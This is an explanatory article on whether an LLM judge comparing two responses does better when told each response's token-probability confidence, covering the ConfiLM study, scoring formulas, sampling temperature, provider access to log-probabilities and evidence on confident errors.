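# Giving an LLM judge the token-level confidence of the responses it compares

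## Pairwise judging and the two kinds of confidence in it

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often need to know which of two models answers better. Open-ended requests, such as those for a travel article or advice on a personal problem, have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. Since about 2023, researchers have given much of this work to another LLM, which reads the answers and returns a verdict. They call this LLM-as-a-judge.

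A pairwise judge normally sees only the finished text of each response. The models that wrote the responses also computed a probability for every token, and the average of those probabilities is a rough measure of confidence in the response. In *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge does better when it also receives this measure. They recorded how confident nine existing judges were in their verdicts, then trained their own judge, ConfiLM, on prompts that state the confidence behind each response.

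### How a pairwise judgment works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of LLM judges. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison can detect small differences that single-answer scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test.

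Xie and colleagues write the pairwise task as

*p* = *f*(*q*, *r*₁, *r*₂; *c*, *θ*)

Here *q* is the instruction, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two responses, *c* is a set of criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, and *θ* stands for the judge's parameters. The verdict *p* is 1, 2 or Tie. Giving the judge the responses' confidence adds two inputs, *u*₁ and *u*₂, one for each response.

Researchers check the verdicts against human labels. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. For ConfiLM, Xie and colleagues hired three annotators, had them choose 1 or 2, with no ties, and settled each label by majority vote. They told the annotators to consider the correctness, coherence, vividness and "confidence" of each response. If the annotators took "confidence" to include the computed score, the labels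 are not fully independent of the signal being tested.

The order of the responses also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, with Claude-v1 favouring whichever answer came first in 75%. The answers were so similar that even people sometimes could not tell them apart, so the test shows the bias close to its worst, and the models are now old. The remedy, which is still in use, is to judge every pair twice with the order reversed. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when both verdicts agreed and otherwise called a tie.

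Xie and colleagues also swap the order of the answers, but in their survey of existing judges they average the counts from the two runs, so their results include half-verdicts. On 80 questions answered by two Llama 2 models, GPT-4o returned 10 wins for the smaller model, 16.5 losses and 53.5 ties. On the same pairs, Llama3-70B-Instruct returned 3 ties. Judges evidently differ a great deal in how readily they declare a tie, and a comparison of judges has to account for that.

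### Response confidence and evaluation confidence

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The token probability is the value it assigned to the token it wrote. A pairwise judgment involves two different scores computed from these probabilities, and both are called confidence.

Xie and colleagues compute response confidence by averaging the probabilities that the generator, the model that wrote the response, gave to all the tokens in it. Evaluation confidence is the probability that the judge gave to the single token stating its verdict, such as the "1" in "The evaluation result is 1".

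In their main example, the prompt is to describe a unique trait of the raccoon. One response describes the masked face, with its black rings around the eyes, and has a response confidence of 87.96%. The other describes an ability to "open and close its eyes while they are closed", and has a response confidence of 68.89%. The judge prefers the response about the mask, with an evaluation confidence of 88.69%.

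87.96% and 88.69% are close only by coincidence. The first is an average over a whole sentence written by one model, and the second is for a single token written by another. Neither figure is the probability that the claim about raccoons having masked faces is true.

Replacing the judge can change evaluation confidence, but it leaves response confidence the same. In the comparison of the two Llama 2 models, the generators' average response confidence was about 0.94 and 0.95. Across six judges reading those same responses, average evaluation confidence ranged from 0.70 for GPT-4o to 0.91 for Llama2-70B-Instruct.

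Response confidence also depends on which model wrote the response. On the same benchmark, Xie and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.944 for Llama2-7B-Instruct and 0.782 for Internlm2.5-7B-chat, a gap almost as wide as the one between the two raccoon answers. A lower figure may therefore reflect the model's usual confidence level and have little to do with the particular answer.

Response confidence requires the token probabilities from when the response was generated, which some providers do not release. Xie and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude models for this reason. Evaluation confidence requires only the judge's token probabilities, so it can be computed for responses from any source.

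### Measuring whether a score or a judge is any good

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking, which matters most for a pairwise judge. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If every correct answer scores 0.95 and every wrong one scores 0.94, the AUROC is 1, but 0.94 is far too high as a probability for the wrong answers. If every answer gets the same score, equal to the overall share of correct answers, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two responses.

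F1 measures how well the judge's verdicts match the human labels. For the verdict "response 1 is better", precision is the share of the judge's "response 1" verdicts that match the human label, and recall is the share of the human "response 1" labels that the judge reproduces. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Data is out-of-distribution for a judge when it differs from the data the judge was trained on. Xie and colleagues trained ConfiLM on general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and tested it on instructions they wrote about the 2024 Paris Olympics. Their hypothesis was specifically about out-of-distribution data, where response confidence might help most because the judge's training is least useful.

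### Why the generator's confidence might help

In the raccoon example, the judge hardly needs help because the bad answer contradicts itself. Judging is harder when both responses read well and one contains an invented fact. When a generator has no good basis for a date, it may spread probability over many possible dates and write one of them. The text shows only the date it wrote, so a judge that does not know the true date cannot tell that the generator was uncertain. The token probability could provide that information.

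Judges do miss errors of this kind. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3 of 20. Information from outside the two responses can therefore improve a verdict, although a worked solution helps far more than a confidence score.

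The idea that low token probability marks invented content comes from work on hallucination, the usual term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. For *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2023), which Xie and colleagues cite, Varshney, Yao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each by hand. Sentences were more often false when their key terms had lower probability. They give the example of a US president's name. A model unsure of the name gives "Joe" a low probability and then "Biden" a high one, because "Biden" so often follows "Joe".

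The signal in that study was modest. Varshney and colleagues flagged false sentences by their lowest token probability, which gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.568, or 0.623 when they used only key terms. Nearly half of the sentences were false, so an uninformative score would have reached almost 0.5. Their better-known result, detecting about 88% of hallucinations, came from checking every key term by web search, so it does not measure how well token probabilities detect false sentences. They call the score a signal, not a guarantee. Their full system uses it only to select which claims to look up, but a judge that receives a confidence score usually cannot look anything up.

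Later work gives firmer evidence that the probabilities contain information the text does not. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained a small network to detect hallucinations from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, without the text. It matched or beat a text-based detector about thirty times its size, and a comparison with a text classifier trained on the same data showed that the advantage came from the probabilities. The result held across eight model families. But the network reads the whole sequence of values, and they argue that a single summary number discards much of the useful information.

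*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) points to one reason. The first token of an invented passage could be distinguished from truthful tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, while later tokens were detected only slightly better than chance. Invented passages were typically six or eight tokens long. In a response of several hundred tokens, one or two informative values are therefore averaged with all the rest. This is the Joe Biden problem again, and it counts against the plain average that Xie and colleagues chose.

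Token probabilities also fall for reasons unrelated to truth. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that a model may be certain of a fact and still have several ways to phrase it, which lowers the probability of any one wording. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared two measures of how much the answers varied. A measure based on wording reached an average AUROC of 0.691 at predicting wrong answers, while one that first grouped answers by meaning reached 0.790. Some of the uncertainty in token probabilities is therefore about phrasing, and a judge that receives one figure per response cannot tell whether a low value reflects doubt about the facts or about how to word them.

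### Why it might mislead

A generator can assign high probability to a false answer. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next, from consistent errors, such as a common misconception learned in training. Uncertainty measures can catch arbitrary errors but are not suited to consistent ones, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

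Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found confident errors even on questions the model could answer correctly. They picked trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, reworded the prompt slightly, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) gives a similar range, 9% to 43%. Both ranges cover only this special class of error, produced with prompts chosen to provoke it, so they don't estimate rates in ordinary use. Correct answers were still more certain overall.

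The finding on chat models is more relevant to judging because the responses that judges compare nearly always come from tuned models. In one setting, about 20% of the errors made by the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the errors made by the instruction-tuned version had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

A judge may also give the confidence number too much weight. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a short note to the prompts of eight judges. It described the text as a revision and gave a low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation but actually drawn at random. Seven of the eight judges lowered their ratings, GPT-4.1 by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a warning to disregard the note did not reduce the effect. In a separate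 test on human-labelled industry data, a wrong earlier label turned about 10% of correct judgments into errors.

Those judges were grading single answers, and a random score deserves no weight. Response confidence carries some information, so it is reasonable for a judge to give it a little weight. The risk is that the judge gives it more weight than its accuracy warrants, particularly when the text alone would have been enough to decide. Labels can influence pairwise comparisons in a similar way. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured responses labelled as recent over those labelled as old, and responses labelled as human-written over those labelled as LLM-written.

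*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the closest parallel, doubt expressed in words, by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Human judges still rated the answers by correctness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had the reference answer in its prompt, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers without these phrases and 48% with them. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%. Xie and colleagues built ConfiLM on the smaller model.

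## Computing a response's confidence and choosing the sampling temperature

Computing a response's confidence takes a few lines of code once the token probabilities are available, but they are harder to get now than when Xie and colleagues did their work. The same text can also receive different confidence scores, depending on the sampling temperature and the point at which the software records the probabilities.

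### From token probabilities to one score

The software converts the model's raw score for each token, called a logit, to a probability before it draws a token. Most interfaces report the natural logarithm of the drawn token's probability, called the log-probability or logprob, because the product of several hundred probabilities is inconveniently small. A log-probability of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, −0.105 to 0.90, and −1.609 to 0.20.

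The procedure is:

1. Generate the response with log-probabilities switched on, and save every token, its log-probability and the sampling settings.
2. Drop the special tokens, such as the marker that ends the model's turn.
3. Raise *e* to each log-probability to recover the probability.
4. Combine the probabilities into one score.

Step 2 matters mainly for short responses. Five tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.97 average 0.80. Including an end marker with probability 0.99 raises the average to 0.83, although the visible text is the same. In a response of 200 tokens, the marker makes almost no difference. Xie and colleagues removed special tokens from the responses because these tokens might bias the judge, but they do not say whether they also left them out of the average.

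For step 4 there are several options. Let *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ be the probabilities of the *n* tokens in the response.

arithmetic mean = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ) / *n*

geometric mean = (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

perplexity = 1 / geometric mean

minimum = the smallest of *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ

mean entropy = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ) / *n*

Xie and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. Raising *e* to the average log-probability gives the geometric mean instead, which is a different score. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so it is lower for more expected text.

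Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at a step, whichever token it went on to write. For step *i* it is

*H*ᵢ = −Σ *P*ᵢ(*v*) ln *P*ᵢ(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely.

The table applies the first four scores to the five-token example and to a longer response with a single weak token.

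| Score | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.20, 0.97 | 200 tokens at 0.95 | The same 200 plus one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.950 | 0.939 |
| Perplexity | 1.44 | 1.053 | 1.064 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

In the short example, the token at 0.20 pulls the arithmetic mean down from 0.95 to 0.80 and the geometric mean from 0.95 to 0.70. The geometric mean is more sensitive to one low value because the logarithm of a probability falls steeply near zero. In the long response, neither mean moves much. The token at 0.10 lowers the arithmetic mean by only 0.004, even if that token is an invented date.

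This dilution casts doubt on the example that Xie and colleagues use to show the value of response confidence. Two models wrote a news report about a rugby match on 29 July 2024, and one of them gave the date as 30 July. The report with the wrong date had a confidence of 0.715, against 0.865 for the other. ConfiLM chose the correct report and gave incorrect dates as a reason, while GPT-4o chose the wrong one. But the date can explain very little of the 0.15 gap. Even if the confidence of ten tokens in a 400-token article fell from 1 to 0, the average would drop by only 0.025. Most of the gap must come from the rest of the text or from differences between the two models that wrote the reports.

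The minimum avoids dilution but is too sensitive to a single unlikely token, even a harmless one. Suppose that at every step one harmless token has probability 0.95 and another has 0.05. Over 200 steps at a temperature of 1, the sampler is almost certain to draw the less likely token at least once, so nearly every long response scores 0.05. Varshney and colleagues limited this problem by scoring single sentences, or only their key terms.

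Chance affects entropy less than it affects token probability. In the same two-token step, the entropy is 0.20 whichever token the sampler draws, while the token probability is either 0.95 or 0.05. But computing entropy requires the probabilities of the tokens the model did not write, so it can only be approximated when an interface lists just the few most likely alternatives.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of formula matters. *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) correlated several scores with GPT-4's grades for the answers of two 7-billion-parameter models to two sets of 80 questions. The product of all the token probabilities had an average correlation of 0.35 for each model. Mean entropy reached 0.42 for one model and 0.55 for the other, and the variance of the token probabilities reached 0.61 and 0.54.

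The product of the token probabilities is a weak point of comparison because it shrinks with every token, to 0.000035 after 200 tokens at 0.95. Its poor result is therefore little evidence about the arithmetic or geometric mean, neither of which Huang and colleagues tested. The result for variance is more interesting because variance measures how much the token probabilities differ, which an average hides. It is 0.09 for the five-token example and zero for five tokens that all have probability 0.80, though the arithmetic mean is 0.80 in both cases. But the models were small, GPT-4 rather than people assigned the grades, and the paper describes a variance of log-probabilities while its formula uses plain probabilities.

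Xie and colleagues compared token probabilities with other measures of confidence, but only for the judge's confidence in its own verdicts. For responses, they report only the arithmetic mean. This is the easiest score to explain and needs only one number per token, but their results don't show that it is the best one to give a judge.

### Who can obtain the probabilities

The four models that generated ConfiLM's data were open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them and read every token probability. Developers who compare commercial models depend on the provider for these probabilities, and in 2026 providers often return none.

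OpenAI's older chat interface still has a setting that returns the log-probability of each token in the message content, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. A reasoning model first writes long reasoning that the user does not see. Those hidden tokens count towards the length limit, but the setting does not return their probabilities because they are not part of the message.

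With the GPT-6 models, turning on reasoning also makes the probabilities of the visible answer unavailable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to delete the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot compute response confidence for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but with reasoning off a model writes a different answer, perhaps a worse one, and the confidence of that answer is not the confidence of the answer users would see with reasoning on.

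Even where the feature exists, it has been unreliable. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the token written, but three produced server errors when the user requested two or more alternatives at each step. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from its smaller version. Without the alternatives, a developer can compute the arithmetic mean but not the entropy.

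OpenAI is also retiring the older models that researchers have used for this kind of work. It has announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, 2027. The version of GPT-4o that Xie and colleagues used as a judge had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026, so other researchers can no longer count on repeating that part of their survey exactly.

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, report that Anthropic's Claude models still provided no log-probabilities as of March 2026.

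For Google's Gemini, the evidence is less clear-cut and comes from users' posts on the company's developer forum. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, tried Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash through two Google interfaces and received no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes a request for log-probabilities to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that worked until one day it returned an error saying the model did not support them. Another user in the thread also lost access on Gemini 2.5. In a third post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a user points out that Google's newer programming interface lacks the older one's field for requesting log-probabilities.

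Open-weight models are therefore the only dependable source. The judge needs a score for both responses to compare their confidence, so the method can be used only when both come from open-weight models or when a provider happens to return the numbers for both.

### Re-scoring a finished response

When the generator has open weights, a developer who saved only the text of a response can still recover its token probabilities. The developer runs the model once on the original prompt followed by the response. At each position, the model computes a distribution over the next token, as it did when generating the response, and the developer looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the text. This usually takes far less time than generating the response did, because the model processes all the positions in parallel.

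Qi and colleagues used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models as judges and obtained the probabilities of their yes-or-no verdicts with such a pass. The same operation can also give the probability of every token in a long response.

Re-scoring a response reproduces its original confidence only if the model version, the system prompt and the formatting around the user's message all match those used to generate it. Saved text can also split into different tokens from the ones the model generated, so it is safer to save the token IDs along with the text.

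A reasoning model's probabilities for its final answer depend on the preceding reasoning, so the developer has to include that reasoning before the answer when computing them. If the reasoning settles on 10 kilograms, the model may then write "10" with near certainty, however uncertain it was earlier. The average over the visible answer may therefore mostly reflect how predictably the model restates its conclusion. Including the reasoning in the average would capture some of the earlier uncertainty, but the reasoning is often much longer than the answer and would dominate the score.

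A developer without access to the generator could re-score its response with some other open-weight model. The result would measure how predictable the text is to that model rather than the generator's confidence, so it could miss the uncertainty that the judge is supposed to be told about.

### How temperature changes the score

Sampling temperature, *T*, divides the raw scores before the software converts them to probabilities. If *z*(*v*) is the raw score of token *v*, its probability after scaling is

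*P*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*) / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*w*) / *T*)

where the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the formula leaves the model's distribution as it is. Lower values concentrate probability on the likeliest token, and higher values spread it out.

If a step has three possible tokens with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.7 they are 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04, and at 1.5 they are 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

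Temperature always affects which token the sampler draws, but whether it also affects the probability recorded for that token depends on the software. Some software records raw probabilities, computed before temperature and the other sampling settings are applied, and some records processed probabilities, computed afterward. If the sampler draws the first token at a temperature of 0.7, the raw probability is 0.67 and the processed probability is 0.77.

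To find the average over many draws, multiply each token's chance of being drawn by the probability that the software records for it, then add the results. At 0.7, processed probabilities give

0.77 × 0.77 + 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.04 × 0.04 ≈ 0.63

and raw probabilities give

0.77 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.24 + 0.04 × 0.09 ≈ 0.56

The next table shows the same calculation at other temperatures. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero.

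| Temperature | Average if processed | Average if raw |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (limit) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The model is the same in every row. Processed probabilities approach 1 at low temperatures because scaling pushes the probabilities of the alternatives toward 0, so the score no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. Raw probabilities change less, but they still fall as the temperature rises because the sampler more often picks tokens with low raw probability.

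Suppose a judge compares two candidates that are the same model. If both run at temperature 0.7 but one server records processed probabilities and the other raw ones, their average scores at this step are 0.63 and 0.56. If both servers record processed probabilities but one candidate runs at 0.7 and the other at 1.5, the scores are 0.63 and 0.42. Recording raw probabilities for both narrows that second gap to 0.56 against 0.46. In each case, a judge that treats a higher score as a sign of a better answer would favour one candidate because of its settings. Even the gap between 0.63 and 0.56 matters for ConfiLM, whose prompt uses a different phrase for each tenth of the scale.

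Models are more certain than this at most steps of ordinary text, so the distortion is usually smaller. With two tokens at 0.95 and 0.05 and a temperature of 0.7, the sampled token's average probability is 0.97 using processed probabilities and 0.94 using raw ones. But the confidence of real responses can differ by just as little, and the distortion would recur throughout the response.

Other sampling settings have a similar effect. Under top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set limit and discards the rest. In the three-token example, with a temperature of 1 and a limit of 0.9, it discards the third token and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The average is then 0.61 using processed probabilities and 0.55 using raw ones, compared with 0.51 without the limit. Users of a commercial interface may not know which settings apply.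 One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspected that OpenAI's interface might accept a top-p value but ignore it and use a fixed 0.98 instead.

Documentation does not always make clear which kind of probability a server returns. *How to get probs directly*, a 2025 thread on the forum for vLLM, a widely used open-source server for open-weight models, explains that version V1 returned log-probabilities from the model's raw output. An option to return processed values, which reflect settings such as temperature, was only planned. Server software changes quickly, so it is better to check, which a developer can do by requesting the first token of the same prompt at two temperatures and listing the most likely tokens each time. A given token's log-probability will stay the same if the values are raw and change if they are processed.

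For a fair comparison, both candidates should run at the same temperature and top-p limit, and both scores should come from raw probabilities. If the original probabilities are missing or were recorded in different forms, re-scoring each response with the model that generated it gives raw probabilities for both. Re-scoring cannot correct for a difference in temperature, because the temperature has already affected the text of each response. Using the same temperature is not always possible, because OpenAI does not let developers set it for the GPT-6 models while they are reasoning.

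### What the temperature experiments found

Xie and colleagues generated all of ConfiLM's training and test responses at a temperature of 0.7. To support that choice, they ran their four generators (Gemma-1.1-7B, Internlm2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B) on the Olympics test instructions three times at each of several temperatures and computed the average response confidence. They concluded that 0.7 gave confidence comparable to greedy decoding while keeping the responses diverse. They measured only confidence, so their claim about diversity relies on the general fact that sampling, unlike greedy decoding, varies the text.

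The meaning of "comparable" depends on whether the probabilities were raw or processed, which the paper doesn't specify. The greedy figures are presumably raw, since fully processed ones would all equal 1. In the three-token example above, greedy decoding gives a raw average of 0.67, and sampling at 0.7 gives 0.63 if processed and 0.56 if raw. In the two-token example, greedy decoding gives 0.95, and sampling at 0.7 gives 0.97 if processed and 0.94 if raw. The processed values are slightly below the greedy average at the uncertain step and slightly above it at the confident one. Over a whole response these differences could partly cancel, and sampling at 0.7 would look like greedy decoding even if the sampler often chose less likely tokens.

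Some of the variation in the scores is also unexplained. Xie and colleagues list the average response confidence of Llama2-7B-Instruct on the same 80 questions once for each combination of judge and judge prompt. The values range from 0.905 to 0.946, although neither the judge nor its prompt can affect the confidence of a response that another model has already written. Xie and colleagues may have generated new responses for some runs, or dropped questions where a judge's output was unusable. A shift of 0.04 in an 80-question average is large enough to obscure a difference between nearby temperatures.

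A pairwise judge uses the difference in confidence between two particular responses. That difference can change sign while the average over the test set stays the same, so even a perfect match between the averages would not show how the two responses in a pair compare. Xie and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy on responses sampled at different temperatures, so their results do not show whether ConfiLM would be more or less accurate with responses sampled at 0.3 or 1.0. Testing this would be expensive because each new temperature produces new responses, and each new pair needs human labels.

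*Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) directly examined the token distributions before and after temperature is applied. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to 500 creative prompts, such as story openings and requests for unusual uses of an object, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At every step they saved the highest raw scores and used them to compute both the raw and the processed distribution. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalise incoherence. Three of the researchers also ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts without knowing the temperatures.

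At a temperature of 1.5, the text was generally incoherent. GPT-4o ranked that response last for 499 of the 500 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all 500. The distributions changed just as abruptly. Parupudi and colleagues took the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the raw probability at each step and measured how much of the processed probability stayed on it. The share was 100% at 0.3, 98% at 0.8 and 87% at 1.5. The 87% figure is probably much too high, because the calculation covers little beyond the 200 highest-scoring tokens, and about 88% of the tokens sampled at 1.5 were outside those 200.

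The best predictor of the rankings was the number of tokens needed to hold 90% of the raw probability at the more certain steps of a response. It had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, while perplexity and three other standard measures reached about 0.76 at most. Ties may account for most of this difference, which Parupudi and colleagues present as a large improvement. If a ranking of three responses has no ties and puts the 1.5 response last, a measure that also puts it last has a correlation of 0.87 with that ranking if it ties the other two, and 0.75 on average if it orders them at random. The token count probably equals 1 for both coherent responses, which would tie them, whereas perplexity almost never produces a tie.

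The winning measure uses only the raw distribution, which removes temperature's direct effect on the numbers. Temperature still affects them through the sampled text. Once a few unlikely tokens have derailed a text, the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens even before any scaling. This indirect effect can be severe at high temperatures.

The more useful finding for judging is that averages and other per-token summaries did not separate responses written at a temperature of 0.8 from those written at 0.3. Human raters were also close to evenly divided on these. The summaries did identify responses written at 1.5, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised those from the text alone. The study covers one small model and creative prompts, which have no factual answers, so it does not show which temperature, 0.3 or 0.8, would make response confidence a better guide to factual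 errors.

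## Whether the more confident response is the better one

Response confidence can help a judge only if the better response tends to have the higher confidence. Most researchers have tested the narrower claim that a model is more confident when its answer to a factual question is correct. Their results range from a strong signal to none, depending on the task and the model.

### Predicting correct answers

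In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested seven small open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The models answered up to 2,000 questions from each benchmark, using greedy decoding. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. TriviaQA has short factual questions, which the models answered with and without a supporting passage. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, which the models solved step by step.

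For each answer, Gorbett and Jana computed the generator's mean entropy and perplexity. They then had another model read the question and answer, without generating any text, and computed the same two scores from the reader's probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones, averaged over 14 or 15 generator-reader pairs.

| Benchmark | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | Reader's entropy | Reader's perplexity |
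|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.743 | 0.656 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.621 | 0.623 |

The generator's perplexity is the closest of these to the average probability that ConfiLM uses, and its usefulness varies widely between models. Its AUROC was 0.885 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with a passage, but between 0.53 and 0.63 for five of the six generators on GSM8K. The sixth, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.425, but that figure is based on few correct answers because the model solved only 5% of the problems.

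One result looks like a measurement fault. On TriviaQA with a passage, Mistral-7B's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.301, so its wrong answers usually looked more confident than its correct ones. Its entropy had an AUROC of 0.847 on the same answers. Under greedy decoding the two scores should roughly agree, because the chosen token has high probability when entropy is low. Gorbett and Jana attribute the poor results for this pair to the reader being almost exactly as accurate as Mistral, but Mistral's perplexity doesn't depend on the reader. The saved text may have been split into different tokens from the ones Mistral generated, which would distort perplexity much more than entropy. Mistral and OLMo-7B show a similar gap without the passage, so the average AUROCs for perplexity on TriviaQA are probably too low.

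A newer test produced similar figures. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-2B answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about a supplied passage. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when computed over the short answer alone. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when they included the rest of the output, which contained a more detailed answer and formatting symbols. The short-answer AUROC averaged 0.73 on six other question sets.

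The drop from 0.80 to 0.64 is a concern for judging because an open-ended response has no marked answer to isolate. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes the pattern behind this dilution, in which entropy is close to zero at most steps and rises sharply at only a few.

Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on only the text of the passage, question and answer. These too reached 0.80, so a trained classifier can do as well without the probabilities. The two methods may still catch different errors, so combining them might help. Gemma-2-2B reached only 0.72 when prompted to judge its own answers, but a judge with 2 billion parameters is far weaker than the ones developers normally use.

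### Confident errors

The main weakness of the signal is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, when the correct year is 1941. Llama's own probabilities don't indicate the error, but Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability when given the same answer.

On MMLU, this kind of error left OLMo-7B's own confidence, measured by entropy, barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.896. With Llama-3-8B as the reader, average perplexity was 154 times higher when only OLMo was wrong than when both models were right, while OLMo's own entropy hardly changed.

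Confident errors also help explain why results differ between tasks. A model's token-level confidence is often low when it can't answer a trivia question, but in a mathematics solution, one wrong step can lead to many lines that follow from it predictably. Gorbett and Jana sorted Mistral's GSM8K solutions into five groups by Mistral's own perplexity and found that accuracy differed by only 8 percentage points across the groups. Sorting the same solutions by Llama-3-8B's perplexity gave a difference of 50 points.

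The reader's perplexity helps only where the reader does not make the same mistake as the generator. On TriviaQA with a passage, it worked better the more accurate the reader was compared with the generator (a correlation of 0.63). On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and two models of similar size from different families often worked well together. But every reader in the study was at least as accurate as its generator, so some of the gain comes from consulting a better model, which a strong judge already is.

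A judge without the generator's probabilities could check an answer in other ways. Across the GSM8K pairs, having the reader solve the problem itself and checking whether the two final answers matched gave an AUROC of 0.898, far above any perplexity score. On MMLU, asking the reader directly whether the answer was correct gave an AUROC of only 0.518, against 0.749 for the reader's perplexity on the same pairs. These small models' token probabilities contained information that their verdicts did not reflect. A judge's verdict may have the same weakness, but the remedy in that case would be to use the judge's own probabilities, which requires no access to the generator.

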